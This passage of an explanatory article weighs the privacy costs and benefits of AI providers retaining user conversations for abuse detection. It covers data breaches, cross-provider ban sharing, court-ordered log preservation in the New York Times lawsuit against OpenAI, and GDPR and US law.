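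Thieves also target stored documents. In October 2025, the chat company Discord said an attack on one of its contractors might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to appeal decisions about their age. An AI provider that asks wrongly banned users for ID would expose them to the same risk. It could reduce the risk by deleting the images after the check and keeping only a scrambled version of the ID number, which would still let it detect a second account opened with the same document.

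### Sharing suspicions with others

Data about a suspected network can also leave the company. Anthropic says it shared intelligence on the cases in its September report with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but it doesn't generally say which details each recipient got.

Providers that share information can catch abusers who use several services, but they can also spread each other's mistakes. If one provider wrongly links a student to a fraud ring and three others copy the ban, the student loses access to four services and has to appeal to companies that may never have seen the evidence.

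The risk depends on what the provider sends. The network address of a hacker's server reveals little about ordinary customers, while a list of email addresses could expose every ordinary customer on it. Recipients could treat such information as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of misuse, and the sender could tell them when it reverses a ban.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A copyright lawsuit has shown how easily a court can override a deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that it had used Times articles without permission. To prove part of their case, the Times and other publishers wanted to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced their work in conversations with users.

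On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted and API traffic that OpenAI normally erases after 30 days. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, though OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

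The court's preservation order did not affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored logs of their requests to preserve. For everyone else, the order overrode OpenAI's policy of deleting data after 30 days.

The next dispute was over whether OpenAI had to give logs to the other side. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI argued that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant conversations. It proposed searching the sample and handing over only the matches. Stein upheld Wang's decision in January 2026.

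The court decided this way because the publishers needed to know both how often ChatGPT reproduced articles and how often it did not, and a sample chosen by their opponent's search terms could have misled them. A protective order limited who could see the conversations and how they could use them. But the re-identification tests showed that removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous, and the users had no part in the lawsuit.

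Although none of this involved coordinated misuse, the logs of an abuse investigation could end up in a similar dispute. Unlike ordinary logs, they would show whom the provider suspected.

### What data-protection law asks

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and people's rights don't outweigh it. Preventing fraud and securing networks can qualify as legitimate interests. Necessity is harder to show, because a provider that could find shared templates from short-lived fingerprints would struggle to justify keeping everyone's full conversations for the same purpose.

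The principle of data minimisation also limits a company to the data it needs, and storage limitation allows it to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as it needs it. Prompts about health, religion or political opinions get extra protection, and a legitimate interest alone isn't enough to process them. This complicates abuse monitoring, because a provider can't know which prompts contain such information until its software has scanned them.

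Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Losing access to a chatbot used for recipes probably wouldn't count, but a ban that stops a freelancer from working might. When the law allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

A decision may still fall under Article 22 if a human reviewer simply approves every flag. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a "fraud network" score could fall under the rule if reviewers nearly always follow it. No court is publicly known to have settled this for AI accounts.

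US law focuses more on disclosure. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally lets a communications provider look at messages on its own systems but restricts it from sharing their contents. Exceptions include consent, protecting the provider's own rights or property, and emergencies that threaten someone's life. Police usually need a warrant to obtain the contents. Account records have weaker protection, and a provider can generally share them with another company.

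Congress wrote the act with email and remote storage in mind, and courts haven't fully settled how it applies to conversations with an AI model. If it does apply, an AI company could tell a rival about a suspicious payment card more easily than it could share the customer's prompts.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises or whose practices unfairly harm consumers. It can also demand documents and testimony from companies it investigates. These powers could lead providers to monitor more, because weak monitoring might look unfair to the public, or to monitor less, because broad monitoring might break a promise to customers.

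### Is a month of everyone's data worth it?

The best argument for retention is that some victims can't protect themselves. A company may not notice for weeks that its key has been stolen, and the organisations the thief attacks aren't the provider's customers. Anthropic says it has seen attackers split operations over many sessions and accounts, and its espionage case shows why investigators need to reconstruct them afterwards. A month is short compared with how long many email services keep messages.

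Critics can reply that Anthropic hasn't shown how many attacks it caught only because it kept the text. Its September report describes no misuse of Fable or Mythos apart from one distillation case. Retention may have helped discourage or catch abusers, but these models also have stronger classifiers, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. The temporary exemption also suggests Anthropic considers the risk acceptable for some customers, though these are companies it can identify and hold to a contract.

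The civil-liberties case starts from the number of innocent people whose conversations are logged. They lose some privacy even if nobody reads those conversations, because courts, thieves and future investigators with other purposes could still obtain the data. Someone who knows this may decide not to ask about an abortion, an addiction or a corrupt employer. The burden is heavier for people on consumer plans, who can't negotiate to keep their own data as a bank can.

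Defenders of retention can argue that deleting everything at once would push providers towards other intrusions, such as demanding ID from every customer or refusing more requests. They can add that vetted banks are less likely to run fraud rings than anonymous new accounts, so different rules aren't necessarily favouritism. These points partly answer the objection, but they don't justify keeping every ordinary user's text for 30 days instead of seven.

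Providers could test that with their own records. For each network they catch, they could record the age of the oldest text they needed to detect it. If text from the past week was enough in nine out of ten cases, a provider could delete unflagged text after seven days and miss few of the networks it now detects. If most cases required text from three or four weeks back, the present rule would be better supported than it is now.
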